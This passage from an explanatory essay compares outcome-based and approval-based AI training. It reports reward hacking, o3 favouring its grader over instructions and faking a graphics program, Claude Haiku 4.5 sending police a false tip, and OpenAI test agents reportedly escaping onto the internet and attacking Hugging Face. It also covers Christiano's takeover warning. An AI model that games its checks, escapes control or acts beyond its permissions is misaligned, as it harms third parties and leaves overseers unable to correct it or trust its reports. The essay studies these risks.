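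Other cases involved little strategy. While doing example tasks on random web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions forbade some actions but not submitting forms, and Anthropic thought the model was producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone. More careful instructions might have prevented the false tip without any change in training.

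### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the best case for leaving the search free. Computers checked a number of the proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026. Someone states the theorem in a formal language, the AI writes a proof in the same language, and a small program confirms that every line follows from the axioms or from earlier lines. The program accepts any valid proof, even one that uses an idea no mathematician would have approved in advance. Under this kind of check, the cheat in the example of the three plans would score zero and the novel plan would win.

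A proof can still be a false success if the theorem is stated wrongly. Suppose someone wants a result about all even numbers but accidentally restricts the formal statement to even numbers that are also odd. No such numbers exist, so the statement is trivially true and the checker accepts a worthless proof. But a person can catch this by reading only the statement, however long or strange the proof is.

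Paul Christiano argues in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) that AI brought more mathematical progress in October 2026 than there had been in the previous decade. It is unclear how much of this progress to credit to outcome training. A valid proof does not show how the model that wrote it was trained, and companies keep many details of their methods private. Golechha and colleagues, for example, did not know the details of Anthropic's later training stages or its environments when they tried to reproduce its results.

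AI has done less well on work that no program can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

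If flexibility helps mainly where evaluation is reliable, we would expect a gap like this, but it could have other causes. Open-ended tasks tend to be longer, and developers have fewer good examples of them to train on. A rejected paper may also simply be weak, with no attempt to exploit a reviewer.

Christiano thinks the gap may soon matter less for AI research. He regards machine learning as similar to mathematics, though messier and more limited by computing power, and asks what would happen if it had the same surge. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports another piece of his evidence, a benchmark of tasks that take freelance workers about ten hours. By November, AI systems completed about 40 per cent of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2 per cent a year earlier. Freelance work is harder to score than a proof, so progress has not been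 limited to tasks a computer can verify.

METR warned in 2025 that reward hacking could hold back automated safety work while leaving automated capability work largely intact. This could happen because researchers can measure whether a new model design learns better or a program runs faster, but have no comparably robust measure of success in alignment research.

### Christiano's warning and the replies

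Twelve years after proposing approval-directed agents, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and people could not stop them. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin summarises his reasoning that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. On this account, penalties sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly, and none of the available remedies is reliable yet. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* adds that, in his argument, a system then begins to treat restrictions, and the people who impose them, as obstacles to its task.

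Christiano's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Rogero reports that OpenAI had kept training its models while they were exploiting an internal system to communicate, which could have reinforced the behaviour. In Wiblin's summary, the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, but the agents had not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over.

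Those missing elements are a large part of the argument, and Anthropic found nothing like them in its own four incidents either. In each, a single model pursued its assigned exercise, with no further goals and no attempt to evade oversight. This is evidence that outcome training makes models pursue tasks recklessly, but not yet that it gives them a general desire for control.

Christiano said that he had no quantitative model behind the warning. He put the chance of a takeover at about even if companies developed AI as fast and as easily as they could, and hoped that caution would make it much lower. Infobae reports that in September he estimated a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15 per cent within three. It also cites the news site Gizmodo, which said that some safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, but thought it would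 be cynical to stop at that explanation.

Kapoor and colleagues take advanced AI seriously but expect human institutions to determine how fast it changes society. They treat alignment as only one of several defences and consider society's resilience the most neglected. Their argument is about how much damage a badly trained model could do, so it is compatible with everything METR and Anthropic observed. If they are right, society can withstand more mistakes while developers learn from them and find better training methods, though Christiano thinks there may be little time for that.

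### Why these cases can't isolate the training method

None of these cases compares two production models that learned the same tasks, one from outcomes and the other from approval. Companies also change several things at once between successive models, including size, training text, tools and safety training. When Mythos 5.1 behaves better than Mythos 5, an outsider can't tell which change was responsible.

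Anthropic had far more information but still found no single root cause of the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident. It found examples of this reasoning in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more frequent during training, which suggests that the training environments did not directly reward it. Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning. The exercises also contributed, because they gave the models false information about the internet connection.

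A company that searches less will report fewer incidents, whatever its training method. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. A fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Some evidence points to training more directly. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, on what o3 does when a person's instructions conflict with what the grader rewards. The model increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed. Anthropic's experiment with 80 hackable environments provides stronger evidence because it compares the same model before and after training. But it tests the effect of environments that reward cheating. It doesn't show what would happen if developers trained on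 outcomes in sound environments, or if an overseer approved each step in the flawed ones.

The problem also arises without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a 2018 study of models that learned to recognise pneumonia in X-rays from labelled examples. The models relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken the scan, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Approval training would also have left some of the hacks in place. A model could write o3's fake graphics program in a single step, and only an evaluator who understood the code would mark it down.
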